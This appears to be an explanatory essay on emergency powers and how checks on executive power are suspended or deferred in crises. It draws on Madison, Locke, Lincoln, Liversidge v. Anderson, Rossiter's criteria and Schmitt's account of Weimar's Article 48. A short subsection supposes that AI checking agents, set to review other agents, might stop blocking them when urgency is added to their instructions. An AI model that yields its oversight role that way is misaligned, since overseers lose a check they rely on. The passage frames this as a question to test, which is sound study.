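# Emergency powers and the suspension of checks in crises

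## What is an emergency power, and which checks does it suspend?

An emergency power is authority to act in a crisis in ways that ordinary law forbids or reserves to another institution. For example, a president may impose tariffs without a vote of the legislature, or a minister may imprison someone without trial. Such powers are hard to reconcile with constitutions that divide authority among a legislature, an executive and courts so that each can block, review or reverse the others' actions. Each of these abilities is called a check, and institutions often leave their checks unused in emergencies.

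In wartime Britain, Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile origin or associations. Sir John Anderson used it to detain Jack Perlzweig, a wealthy businessman and volunteer Royal Air Force officer who went by the name Robert Liversidge. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the cause was. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (November 1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Secretary need only act in good faith and that no court could examine his grounds. Lord Atkin dissented. *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent* (2017), by Susan Kiefel, then chief justice of Australia, quotes his complaint about judges who "show themselves more executive minded than the executive".

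### Madison's argument

James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, makes the best-known argument that rival institutions will restrain one another. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Madison argued that external safeguards had proved inadequate to keep the departments of government apart, so the departments themselves had to hold one another in place.

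Madison argued that each department of government needs a will of its own. The members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on another for their pay. He allowed an exception for judges, because their selection calls for special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. But separate wills are not enough. The "great security", he wrote, is to give the people who run each department both the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to do it: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A legislator who cares about personal standing will defend the legislature, because that standing depends on the legislature's powers. Officials don't have to be good for this to work, since opposed interests make up for "the defect of better motives". Rivalry-based restraint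 is restraint that comes from rivals blocking one another rather than from anyone's character.

Madison's argument depends on each branch wanting to resist when resistance matters. Officeholders who are separately appointed and hold a veto can still lose the will to resist, because loyalty to a party or fear of an enemy army may matter more to them than the rights of their office. Madison came close to this problem when he considered giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature. He feared that the executive might not use it "with the requisite firmness" on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. That is the essay's only remark on extraordinary occasions. Madison worried mainly about the legislature, which he thought would always predominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it in two and fortify the executive. Emergencies usually shift power toward the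 executive instead.

Madison's remedy for oppressive majorities has a similar gap. He expected that a majority would seldom combine for an unjust purpose in a large republic with many interests and sects. But a war or an epidemic can give most of those interests, and the branches of government, a common aim for a while.

### Three forms of emergency power

People disagree about what counts as an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), a report by the research staff of the US Congress, lists four aspects: an emergency is sudden and of unknown duration, it threatens life or well-being, somebody has to perceive it, and it calls for an immediate response that rules cannot fully specify in advance. Perception is the most difficult of these because a constitution does not always settle whose perception counts. For the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, in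 *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the paradigm case was an imminent threat to the state's existence. Governments use the term much more loosely in practice. For example, an American statute of 1970 let the president control wages and prices for about three years as an economic emergency measure.

Some emergency powers are written into constitutions. Most constitutions now have articles on emergencies, which typically set out who may declare one and what the government may then do. The US Constitution has very little on the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only provision it allows to be suspended in a national emergency is habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention.

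Far more emergency powers come from statutes. Many are standby powers, which the executive can use only after declaring an emergency. In 1973 a US Senate committee counted about 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which abolished or changed some of these provisions and required the president to declare an emergency formally and name the powers in use. The 2024 update of the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists 137 powers that a declaration may make available to the president, though the two counts may rest on different definitions. Regulation 18B also rested on a statute, since Parliament had authorised detention rules of this kind in August 1939, shortly before the war.

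Officials also act outside the law and justify it by necessity alone. In the spring of 1861, with southern states seceding and Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded southern ports, enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men and called for 42,032 volunteers. The constitution gives the power to raise armies to Congress. Lincoln told Congress in July that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", because of public necessity, and trusted that it would ratify them. Congress approved the increase in the forces. Lincoln also maintained that he had done nothing beyond the constitutional powers of Congress, which meant only that Congress could have authorised his actions.

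The classic statement of the case for necessity is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke defined prerogative as the power to act at discretion for the public good, without the authority of the law and sometimes against it. He argued that this power is needed because legislatures do not sit all the time, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. He added that applying a law rigidly can do harm, as when it prevents officials from pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. As the Congressional Research Service points out, Locke did not confine prerogative to war or even to great urgency, so his concept is wider than emergency power. He did limit it by its purpose. The people tolerate prerogative while it serves them, and if a dispute arises, they consider whether its use tends to their good or their hurt.

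Locke saw a danger in this tolerance. People seldom examine prerogative while a ruler uses it well, so in English history it had grown largest under the wisest and best princes. Their successors, with other aims, "would draw the actions of those good rulers into precedent" and claim as a right of office what the people had only let pass. Locke therefore repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to liberty. The danger can begin with a justified use of the power, because people stop examining it and still don't examine it under later rulers who deserve less trust.

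Locke also provided no institution to check the abuse of prerogative. He wrote that "there can be no judge on earth" between an executive with prerogative and a legislature that depends on the executive to convene it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance, and he expected them to do so only when the majority felt the harm. Lincoln's case shows that control over convening matters in practice, because he chose when the special session of Congress would meet and put it off until July.

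Later American presidents disagreed about how much of Locke's view to accept. Theodore Roosevelt believed that a president could do anything the nation needed unless the constitution or a statute forbade it. William Howard Taft, his successor, replied that the office had "no undefined residuum of power". The Congressional Research Service groups Roosevelt with Locke, but unlike Locke, Roosevelt did not think the executive could act against the law. In the twentieth century the argument moved to whether law can govern emergencies at all, which the German jurist Carl Schmitt denied, and whether a constitution can survive a temporary dictatorship, which the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought possible.

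### Suspension and deference

A check can stop working either through suspension, when a legal act removes it, or through deference, when those who still hold it choose not to use it.

In March 2025, the US House of Representatives suspended a check that lets opponents of a national emergency force a vote on ending it. President Donald Trump had declared three such emergencies on 1 February to impose tariffs, as Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) recounts. Under the National Emergencies Act, a resolution to end an emergency should reach the floor within 15 calendar days of its introduction and come to a vote within three more, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Congress should not redefine calendar day to avoid tariff vote*. The Republican majority kept these deadlines from running out by adding a provision to a procedural resolution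 that was mostly about other bills. Under that provision, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.J. Res. 25* (2025), each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for this purpose. Republicans did the same in April for a wider set of tariffs. Virginia Foxx, who chaired the committee that drafts such rules, said that Democrats had done something similar over the Covid-19 emergency, as Hill and Desrochers reported in *House GOP leaders move to quash vote on Trump tariffs* (2025).

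The House regained the check in February 2026, when the ban on a vote expired and three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The vote was largely symbolic, because the president could veto the resolution and Congress had almost no chance of overriding him. The case also doesn't fit the definition perfectly. The rule suspended a check from the minority's point of view, but the House had imposed it on itself, and the majority could have reversed it at any time.

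When courts defer to the government, no such text records it. In Liversidge's case, the wording of the law had, if anything, changed in the courts' favour. The first draft of Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain a person "if satisfied" that it was necessary. Lord Bingham, a former senior judge of the House of Lords, explained in a lecture on the case that this wording left the judgment to the minister alone. The version in force by 1941 required "reasonable cause to believe". Eight days after the ruling, according to Hansard (1941), the record of British parliamentary debates, Commander Bower told the House of Commons that members had insisted on the change because they objected to the minister's sole discretion, and that the judges had now given the new words the meaning of the old ones. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, replied that he was advised that Bower was "incorrectly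 informed".

The majority's own reasoning makes it hard to attribute the result to the text. Viscount Maugham, the senior judge in the House of Lords, did not deny that, without a context, "reasonable cause" would ordinarily mean that a cause existed in fact. Lord Macmillan, as Kiefel reports, thought that when the life of the nation was at stake, words might bear a meaning that courts would be slow to give them in peacetime. The danger changed how the judges read an unchanged law. But Maugham also argued that only the executive could judge whether it was necessary to control a suspect, and that the evidence would often be too secret for a courtroom. Two eminent contemporary legal scholars, Sir William Holdsworth and Arthur Goodhart, sided with the majority. On this view, the judges had no check to give up. Maugham's concession about the ordinary meaning weakens that view but does not refute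 it.

Maugham also observed that the minister was subject to the control of Parliament. When members of Parliament then asked for a change in the law, Churchill replied that the House had conferred the powers freely, that it would have raised any abuse of them, and that the government would not volunteer to return them while the danger was so severe. So the court relied on Parliament to watch the minister, and the government took Parliament's silence about abuse as proof that there had been none. A separate literature examines why rivals stand aside in this way, whether from fear, party loyalty or lack of information. In practice, deference differs from suspension in how it can be undone. Opponents of the calendar rule could try to repeal a sentence or wait for a set date, whereas a legislature that wants to undo deference must get a court to use a power the court already has, or write the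 same instruction again in stronger words.

### Four stages

An emergency can be broken into four stages:

1. Someone declares an emergency, or acts as if one existed.
2. Power moves, usually to the executive.
3. The checks on that power yield, through suspension or deference.
4. The power ends, or it stays.

The division adapts one by the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions* summarises theirs as separating the proclamation of an emergency, the exercise of the powers and the decision to restore normal rule. The yielding of checks is a separate stage here because the executive can gain power while the checks still hold. Regulation 18B gave the Home Secretary his power at the start of the war, and the courts could still have demanded his reasons in 1941. Scholars also disagree most about this stage. *The Bound Executive* (2021)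 describes a conventional view that ordinary checks effectively disappear in a crisis, and questions it with evidence from the 2020 pandemic.

Approval can come after the action, as it did for Lincoln. Emergencies that do end may end late. Woodrow Wilson declared an emergency in shipping on 5 February 1917, and Congress ended it on 3 March 1921, more than two years after the fighting in Europe had stopped.

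### AI agents as checks on one another

Developers can build a version of Madison's arrangement out of software. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A checking agent is an AI agent whose task is to review, block or report what other agents do. For example, one agent might write and install software while a checking agent reads each change and can refuse it. The checking agent has the means to resist that Madison called for. Its training and instructions determine whether it has anything like the motive he described, since it has no salary or career tied to its office, and two copies of the same model may not have separate wills in his sense. A single line in the instructions can introduce urgency, meaning a deadline or a warning of serious loss that makes delay look harmful. The history of courts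 and legislatures can suggest where such a system might fail, but it is evidence about people, and experiments on a single AI agent don't show what several would do together. The question to test, for both human institutions and AI agents, is whether restraint that depends on rivalry survives urgency.

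## Can a temporary dictatorship protect a constitution? Rossiter's answer

In an emergency, the Roman Republic suspended the rivalry between its officials by giving one man, the dictator, most of the powers of the state. He had to give them up within six months. Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), used this office as a standard for judging modern emergency governments. He used the term "constitutional dictatorship" for a temporary concentration of power that aims to save a constitutional order and then ends.

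### The Roman dictatorship

Rome's ordinary constitution made quick action difficult. Two consuls headed the government for one-year terms, and each could veto the other. Officials called tribunes could veto them both, and citizens could appeal to an assembly against serious sentences. When the Senate judged that the republic was in grave danger, it could propose a dictator, and one of the consuls then named someone other than himself to the post. A formal law gave the dictator his authority and defined his task. The procedure rarely took more than two or three days.

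Rossiter counted about ninety Roman dictatorships in three hundred years. Around fifty were created to fight wars and at least four to put down unrest at home. The Romans later used the office for minor jobs too, such as holding elections when the usual officials were away. A wartime dictator could call up every man in Rome and execute people without appeal for crimes against the state, and no other official could veto him.

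The Roman dictator needed the Senate's consent to draw public money, and he could not start an offensive war, judge civil cases or alter the republic he was there to defend. His decrees had the force of law only while he held office. His term was limited to six months because the early Romans fought only in summer, and by convention he had to resign as soon as he had finished his task. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus left his plough, defeated the enemy and went home after sixteen days. In 363 BC Manlius Imperiosus became dictator only to hammer in a sacred nail, a rite for ending a pestilence. When he tried to act as a full military dictator, the tribunes forced him out.

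According to Rossiter, no dictator in those three centuries overstayed his term or used the office to overthrow the republic. The early record is doubtful, since Rossiter called the story of Cincinnatus semi-legendary and the Roman historian Livy could not establish who the first dictator was. Rossiter also conceded that the patricians, Rome's ruling class, had used the office a few times against the plebeians, the common people, so a dictator could respect every time limit and still serve one side.

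The plebeians distrusted the office and gradually won back the right of appeal and the tribunes' veto. A commander with a six-month term was also of little use once Rome's wars of conquest went on through the winter. The last wartime dictator left office in 216 BC and the last of any kind in 202 BC. More than a century later Sulla, and then Julius Caesar, took the title and all of the old office's powers, but with none of its restraints and no outside limit on their terms.

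### The case for concentrating power

Rossiter argued that democratic government, which works by debate and compromise, is built for peace. In a war, a rebellion or an economic collapse, the same checks that prevent arbitrary rule can prevent a state from defending itself. The government must therefore become temporarily stronger, as much as the danger requires, and the people will have fewer rights. Power moves to the executive and the central government, which can intervene in areas normally closed to them, such as prices and the press. Some of the usual legal limits are also lifted, so that soldiers may search a house without a warrant. The only legitimate purpose of these changes is to end the crisis and restore normal times.

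Rossiter drew his evidence from the United States, Britain, France and the German Republic of 1919–1933, which was destroyed partly through the emergency powers in Article 48 of its constitution. Britain and the United States came through both world wars as democracies. France came through the First World War as one, but its republic fell in 1940 after the German invasion. Rossiter took these cases as proof that temporary dictatorship can work. They are weaker evidence that it was necessary, since all four states used emergency powers and none shows what would have happened without them. Rossiter admitted that dictatorship was not certain to resolve a crisis, least of all an economic one.

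Rossiter called his title, *Constitutional Dictatorship*, "little more than a convenient hyperbole" when applied to the United States. The country had kept closely to its peacetime forms of government during the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars. Congress continued to sit, and elections were held on time. In a 1962 preface, he wrote that he would now probably replace the title with the subtitle, *Crisis Government in the Modern Democracies*, and reserve "constitutional dictatorship" for martial law and similar institutions, under which military commanders govern civilians.

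### The eleven criteria

Rossiter thought these powers were dangerous. They could help someone to carry out a coup or keep a privileged group in office, and even decent officials would abuse them at times. He therefore offered eleven criteria by which citizens could judge any use of them. Three of them concern the start of an emergency:

1. No one should begin a constitutional dictatorship unless it is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
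2. The people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins.
3. The government should make specific provision for its end before it begins.

Four concern the use of the power:

4. Every use should have a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. Officials should not override any right or change any procedure more than the crisis strictly requires.
6. No measure should be permanent in character or effect.
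7. Those who govern should represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitutional order, which usually means a coalition.

The last four concern the end:

8. Officials should ultimately answer for everything they did.
9. The people who hold the power should not decide when it ends.
10. The power should not outlast the crisis.
11. Political and governmental conditions should return as nearly as possible to what they were before.

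Some of these conditions are less strict than they look. Rossiter allowed a permanent measure if it was indispensable, the government admitted what it was doing, and the people or their representatives later approved. He called the demand for broad representation a "pious hope" in most circumstances. He also thought that if the law provides too little emergency power, officials will break it and weaken respect for it, but if it provides too much, they will use that power for every difficult problem.

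The rules about who decides when emergency power begins and ends best protect the other rules, because anyone who holds that power has a reason to claim that an emergency exists and that it has not ended. Rossiter took the rule about who decides when it begins from Rome, and he complained that most of the American president's emergency powers came into force when the president himself declared an emergency. He proposed that Congress vote at once on every such declaration and that Congress alone be able to end the emergency.

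He also noticed that Congress can give a president power by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the repeal. Johnson (2020) describes in *Executives in Crisis* how this mattered in 2019. Congress had refused to fund a wall on the Mexican border, and President Trump declared an emergency to build it anyway. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the emergency continued.

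### Lincoln's eleven weeks

Between the outbreak of the Civil War on 12 April 1861 and the meeting of Congress on 4 July, Abraham Lincoln governed almost alone. He blockaded the southern ports, enlarged the army, called up 75,000 militiamen and pledged the government's credit for $250 million. Although the constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved, he had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York for military needs. He chose private citizens because he thought too many government employees were disloyal. He also closed the mail to "treasonable correspondence" and had suspects held in military custody.

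Lincoln's most disputed measure was suspending habeas corpus. Mobs in Baltimore had attacked troops on their way to Washington, and on 27 April he authorised the army to suspend the right along the route from Philadelphia. Almost everyone at the time believed only Congress could do this. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that the president had no such power, and Lincoln ignored the ruling.

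Rossiter did not score Lincoln against the eleven criteria, but his account supplies most of the evidence for doing so.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to save the state | Largely | An armed rebellion threatened the Union, though not every measure was clearly indispensable |
| Holder does not decide the start | No | Lincoln appointed himself |
| Provision for an end | Partly | He set a date for Congress to meet, but no date for his powers to lapse |
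| Basis in law | Partly | An act of 1795 covered the militia, but no law covered the larger army or the Treasury payments |
| No more than necessary | Disputed | Civilian life went on much as before, but he left Congress out for eleven weeks |
| No permanent measures | Largely | The measures served the war, and emancipation came later |
| Broad representation | No | One man governed in the absence of a divided Congress |
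| Responsibility afterwards | Partly | He reported to Congress in July and faced the voters in 1864, but he defied Taney |
| Holder does not decide the end | No | He chose when Congress would return and kept control of habeas corpus afterwards |
| Does not outlast the crisis | Largely | He kept his new powers throughout the war, but the war was the crisis |
| Return to earlier conditions | Partly | Government was mostly normal after 1865, but the precedent remained |

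Lincoln broke both rules about who decides. Rossiter excused him, saying he "had no alternative", but Rossiter's own narrative suggests that Lincoln could have summoned Congress as soon as the fighting began. Rossiter called the delay "rather arbitrary" and thought that Lincoln wanted to crush the rebellion quickly, without an unpredictable Congress in the way.

This is awkward for the theory, because Rossiter wrote that to disregard any one of the criteria completely was to disregard the theory of emergency powers itself, yet he called Lincoln's eleven weeks the "paragon" of constitutional dictatorship. He seems to have judged Lincoln by his character and by the result. Lincoln was lenient towards his critics, let elections go ahead during the war and preserved the Union. But nobody in April 1861 could have known the result, and a test that relies on the ruler's character gives little protection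 against a bad ruler. Rossiter saw this danger and wrote that Lincoln had "set a precedent for bad men as well as good", which is close to Locke's warning about the reigns of good princes.

### Who would enforce the criteria?

Rossiter relied mainly on the legislature to enforce the criteria. He thought that it alone could make them effective limits, and he wanted it to stay in session through any long emergency. He also gave good reasons to doubt that it would enforce them. Executives usually ask for more power than they need, he wrote, and courts are powerless to stop them. Where the executive has a disciplined majority in the legislature, one can't expect the legislature to decide independently either. So the criteria depend on other institutions staying alert when they are most inclined to yield.

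During the Civil War, members of Congress fought hard over who should run the war but much less over the people arrested. From December 1861 a joint committee investigated the conduct of the war. It helped to remove several generals and produced eight volumes of reports, many of them hostile to Lincoln. But Congress accepted the arrests. It did not authorise the president to suspend habeas corpus until March 1863, almost two years after he had first done so, and then it ratified his earlier suspensions as well. This is roughly what we would expect from Madison's argument, because ambition gives a politician no particular reason to protect anyone outside his own institution.

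Britain in 1945 is better evidence for Rossiter. On 9 May, the day after VE Day, the Home Secretary announced that the government had revoked 84 defence regulations in full and 25 in part. They included Regulation 18B, under which the government had detained Robert Liversidge. Parliament's authorisation still had months to run, so ministers gave up these powers before they had to. This satisfied the rule that emergency power should not outlast the crisis, but it depended on ministers' willingness to give up power.

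Rome's success may have depended on the same thing. Rossiter attributed it to the sacred character of the office, to the forbearance of citizens, and to leaders "of good sense and good will". Madison had wanted a constitution that could work without such leaders. The tribunes who removed Manlius fit Madison's account better, since they were rival officials ready to use their check.

### Lasting changes and later critics

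Of Rossiter's criteria, the return to earlier conditions is the least well met in his own evidence. He found that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent change, always towards a more powerful state. Even in Britain, lawmaking by administrative decree became permanent, and in December 1945 a new Labour government secured a five-year extension of many economic controls, which suited its own programme. Rossiter accepted such changes because he thought it better to become "one-tenth of a permanent dictatorship" than to lose the whole constitution. He meant the fraction figuratively, but he also expected emergencies to become more frequent. If each one removed a tenth of what remained of the constitution, seven would remove more than half of it.

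Scholars still disagree about whether emergencies add up in this way, and Johnson sets out the dispute among three American law professors. Kim Lane Scheppele argues that the United States treats its many small emergencies as normal government, so each one raises the baseline of executive power. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply that institutions change in no consistent direction and that a lasting increase in executive power may be an improvement. Johnson objects that an increase that looks harmless at first may later serve a president who ignores informal limits. This objection holds even if power doesn't grow after every crisis, because such a president may need only one useful precedent.

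The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben makes a more basic criticism. Antal (2025) reports in *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures on Democracy and Legal Systems* that Agamben considers the idea of constitutional dictatorship self-contradictory, because the measures that should protect a democratic constitution become a cause of its decay. This seems too strong as a claim about every case, since a measure can damage a constitution somewhat and still save it, as Rossiter believed had happened in Britain and the United States. The criticism has more force against repeated use of emergency powers. Antal also cites the Swedish scholar Herbert Tingsten, who thought that limited and supervised emergency power could in theory be compatible with democracy but that its systematic use would dissolve democratic government.

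Rossiter assumes that there is a normal order to return to. Meierhenrich (2021), in *Constitutional dictatorships, from colonialism to COVID-19*, keeps the term "constitutional dictatorship" but uses it to study domination and violence, starting with colonial rule, and connects "emergency" with everyday government. For people under colonial rule, a return to normal would not have restored democracy.

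An emergency with no foreseeable end causes a similar problem. William Quirk, a law professor who introduced a new edition of Rossiter's book in November 2001, admired the criteria but pointed out that an open-ended war on terrorism cannot meet most of them. In *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency*, the former White House counsel John Dean (2002) wanted Congress to revise and codify the emergency laws before another attack, since fear and anger would lead to bad decisions afterwards. This advice is sensible, but legislatures seldom follow it. Rossiter had observed that democracies rarely, if ever, create emergency powers except under the pressure of a crisis.

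Johnson doubts that writing such powers into a constitution helps at all. He compares the United States, which has no general emergency clause, with Weimar Germany, France under Charles de Gaulle and India under Indira Gandhi, which all had one. He concludes that explicit clauses encourage executives to overreach, especially to stay in office. The comparison can't show that such clauses usually lead to overreach, since Johnson chose the three foreign cases partly because emergency powers had let a dictatorial regime take hold there, at least for a time. He prefers the American system, but says it works only if presidents respect informal limits on their power.

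## Can law bind the exception? Schmitt's argument and the replies

Rossiter's criteria rest on the assumption that law can settle who takes emergency power and when that person must give it back. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a conservative German professor of constitutional law, argued that law can settle neither in the gravest cases. He developed this argument under the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919–1933, and later used his theories to serve the Nazi regime. Legal scholars who find his politics repellent still respond to his argument because some of its premises are hard to deny.

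### Two kinds of dictatorship

Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921) is a history of dictatorship from Rome onwards. He summarised the book's main distinction in a short 1926 entry, which Endnotes has published in English. A dictator, he wrote, uses state power free of legal limits to overcome an abnormal situation, such as war or civil unrest. The word therefore has meaning only in relation to a normal condition, which the dictator is supposed to either restore or create.

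A commissarial dictator holds a commission under the existing constitution and may suspend parts of it, but only to save or restore it. The early Roman dictators were of this kind, and so is Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship. A sovereign dictator sets the whole constitution aside to make a new one. No existing law can authorise that, so he claims to act for the people, whose right to give themselves a constitution comes before any constitution. Schmitt's usual example was a national assembly after a revolution, such as the one that governed Germany in 1919 until the Weimar constitution came into force. A revolutionary party can also rule in this way until the people can express their will freely, though Schmitt observed that the party itself decides when that time has come.

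Schmitt at first approved of commissarial dictatorship. According to *States of Exception in American History* (Gerstle and Isaac, 2020), he regarded Lincoln as a temporary dictator who had preserved the republic, and he turned to a more drastic theory only when he came to fear the spread of Bolshevism in the early 1920s. His distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship depends on the dictator's aim. This makes it hard to apply during a crisis, because a ruler who means to save the constitution may at first issue the same orders as one who means to replace it.

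### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) presents the more drastic theory and opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a situation that existing law cannot foresee and in which the legal order may be suspended. It involves authority that is unlimited in principle and the suspension of the entire existing order, so many emergency decrees do not qualify. Britain's Regulation 18B would fall far short because it left most of English law in force.

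His argument has four steps:

1. No rule can list every emergency, or set out in advance what it will take to end one.
2. Someone must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it.
3. Nobody can derive that decision from the rules. At most, a constitution can name the person who makes it.
4. Whoever makes the decision can suspend the law, and is therefore the sovereign.

Schmitt supported the third step by arguing that rules presuppose normal conditions. A law that gives tenants thirty days to appeal against eviction, for example, presupposes that the courts are open and the post arrives. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," he wrote. Somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the law to apply, and the law cannot settle the question because its application depends on the answer. He concluded that every legal order rests on a decision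 and not on a norm.

Schmitt thought that divided power only hides this decision. He relied on Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist, who argued that if a prince needed the consent of a senate or the people to suspend a law, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people. Bodin considered that absurd, and Schmitt agreed that sovereignty could not be divided. On this view, Madison described how a government works when little is at stake. A president, a parliament and the courts can then share power because nothing forces them to find out whose judgment prevails. If they disagree about whether the state is in mortal danger, either they stay deadlocked or one of them wins, and the winner was already the sovereign. Schmitt wrote that liberal constitutions "repress the question of sovereignty" by making officials control one another. He thought time limits and lists of permitted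 measures make the question less pressing but do not remove it.

One of Schmitt's own remarks fits badly with this. He wrote that the emergency article of the Weimar constitution, "if applied without check", would grant the same power that had made a French king sovereign under an earlier charter. That condition implies that a working check affects who is sovereign.

### Article 48

That article was Article 48. Its second paragraph, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution* (1919), let the president "take the measures necessary" when public order and security were seriously disturbed or endangered, using the army if needed. He could temporarily suspend seven articles on basic rights, which protected personal liberty, the home, private correspondence, free expression, assembly, association and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament,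 without delay, and it could cancel the measures by a simple majority. Formally, this was a stronger check than the American one, which a president can block with a veto. The chancellor or a minister also had to countersign each decree, but the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor.

Most German jurists held that the president could set aside the seven listed articles and no others. Schmitt disagreed. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, explains that Schmitt traced the two key sentences to separate drafting committees and argued that the second limited only which basic rights the president could suspend, not what other measures he could take. The constitution also called for a law to define the details and limits of the power, but the Reichstag never passed one.

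Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, often used Article 48 to defend the republic. He issued decrees under it after right-wing terrorists murdered the politician Matthias Erzberger in 1921 and the foreign minister Walther Rathenau in 1922, according to *Law for the Protection of the Republic* (1922) in German History in Documents and Images. But in the autumn of 1923 the national government also used it against the elected governments of two states, Saxony and Thuringia. In Saxony, according to Schmitt's entry in Endnotes, the military commander banned the state parliament from meeting and a government commissioner dismissed ministers. By the usual count, the republic's presidents used Article 48 more than 250 times.

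The main test of the Reichstag's check came in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg put it into force by decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then used a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued a new version while there was no parliament to object. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. From then on the Social Democrats let Brüning's decrees stand, because they feared that his fall would bring in something worse. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees. The check failed first because the president could dissolve the Reichstag, and later because the Reichstag chose not to use it.

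On 20 July 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, used an Article 48 decree to remove the government of Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of Germany's population and a police force under Social Democratic control. Papen took charge of Prussia himself, citing street violence and alleging that the state had breached its duties. Prussia sued, and Schmitt was one of the lawyers who defended the national government. In October the constitutional court in Leipzig found no breach of duty and held that the dismissed ministers could still represent Prussia in the upper house. But it also held that the president could hand their executive powers to a commissioner to restore security. The court had therefore reviewed the use of emergency powers, but its ruling left Papen in control of the Prussian police.

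Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. A decree of 4 February restricted the press and public meetings. On 28 February, the day after an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building, another decree suspended all seven articles on basic rights "until further notice" and let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police arrested thousands of Communists, including members of parliament. On 23 March the newly elected Reichstag, with the Communist members in prison or in hiding, passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The act was a constitutional amendment and did not rest on Article 48, but the decrees had cleared the way for it. In Schmitt's terms, the government had used commissarial powers to prepare a sovereign dictatorship.

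Schmitt had helped to strengthen the president's position. Scheuerman (2000) describes him as a prominent adviser to the Brüning and Papen governments, which ruled through Article 48. In 1931 he argued that the president should be the guardian of the constitution, and in 1932 that parties hostile to the constitution should not have an equal chance to win power. Schwab reads this as an attempt to save the republic from the Nazis and the Communists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* is more sceptical, and describes his declared defence of the constitution as at times hardly distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one. The president whom Schmitt had wanted as guardian went on to appoint Hitler and sign the decree of 28 February.

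Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and took a seat on the Prussian State Council. He publicly defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Rivals who thought him an opportunist forced him out of his positions of influence in 1936, and he remained unrepentant after the war. Scholars still argue over whether he supported the Nazis out of ambition or conviction. His conduct is a reason to distrust his account of his own motives, but we can't use it to identify which step of his argument is wrong.

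### Do the steps hold?

The first step is true, but it is also true of ordinary law. No statute lists every way a driver can be careless, yet courts still decide whether a driver was careless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, legal systems contain rules about who may decide as well as what to decide, so an authority can have a legal basis even where the law does not dictate its answer. Schmitt accepted that a constitution can name the person who acts in an emergency, but he denied that it could usefully do more.

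The second step doesn't follow, because every emergency can require someone to decide about it without one person deciding about every emergency, or about every part of one. A president can declare an emergency, a legislature can extend it and a court can release a prisoner. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Far Reaching Constitutional Context of the Manchester Arena Terrorist Attack* gives a practical example, describing the response to the bombing as a joint project in which nobody had unlimited power. Schmitt could fairly answer that the bombing never threatened the existence of the British state. His better reply is Bodin's worry about deadlock. But a constitution can settle a deadlock beforehand through any of several rules for splitting the decision between institutions, such as one under which a measure lapses unless the legislature approves it. If the two sides disagree, the rule determines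 the result and neither has to be sovereign.

Schmitt might say that in a real catastrophe the executive would ignore the lapse. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how officials behave, so it needs evidence from actual crises and does not follow from the fact that rules are incomplete. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who defend a strong executive, make a similar prediction about American institutions.

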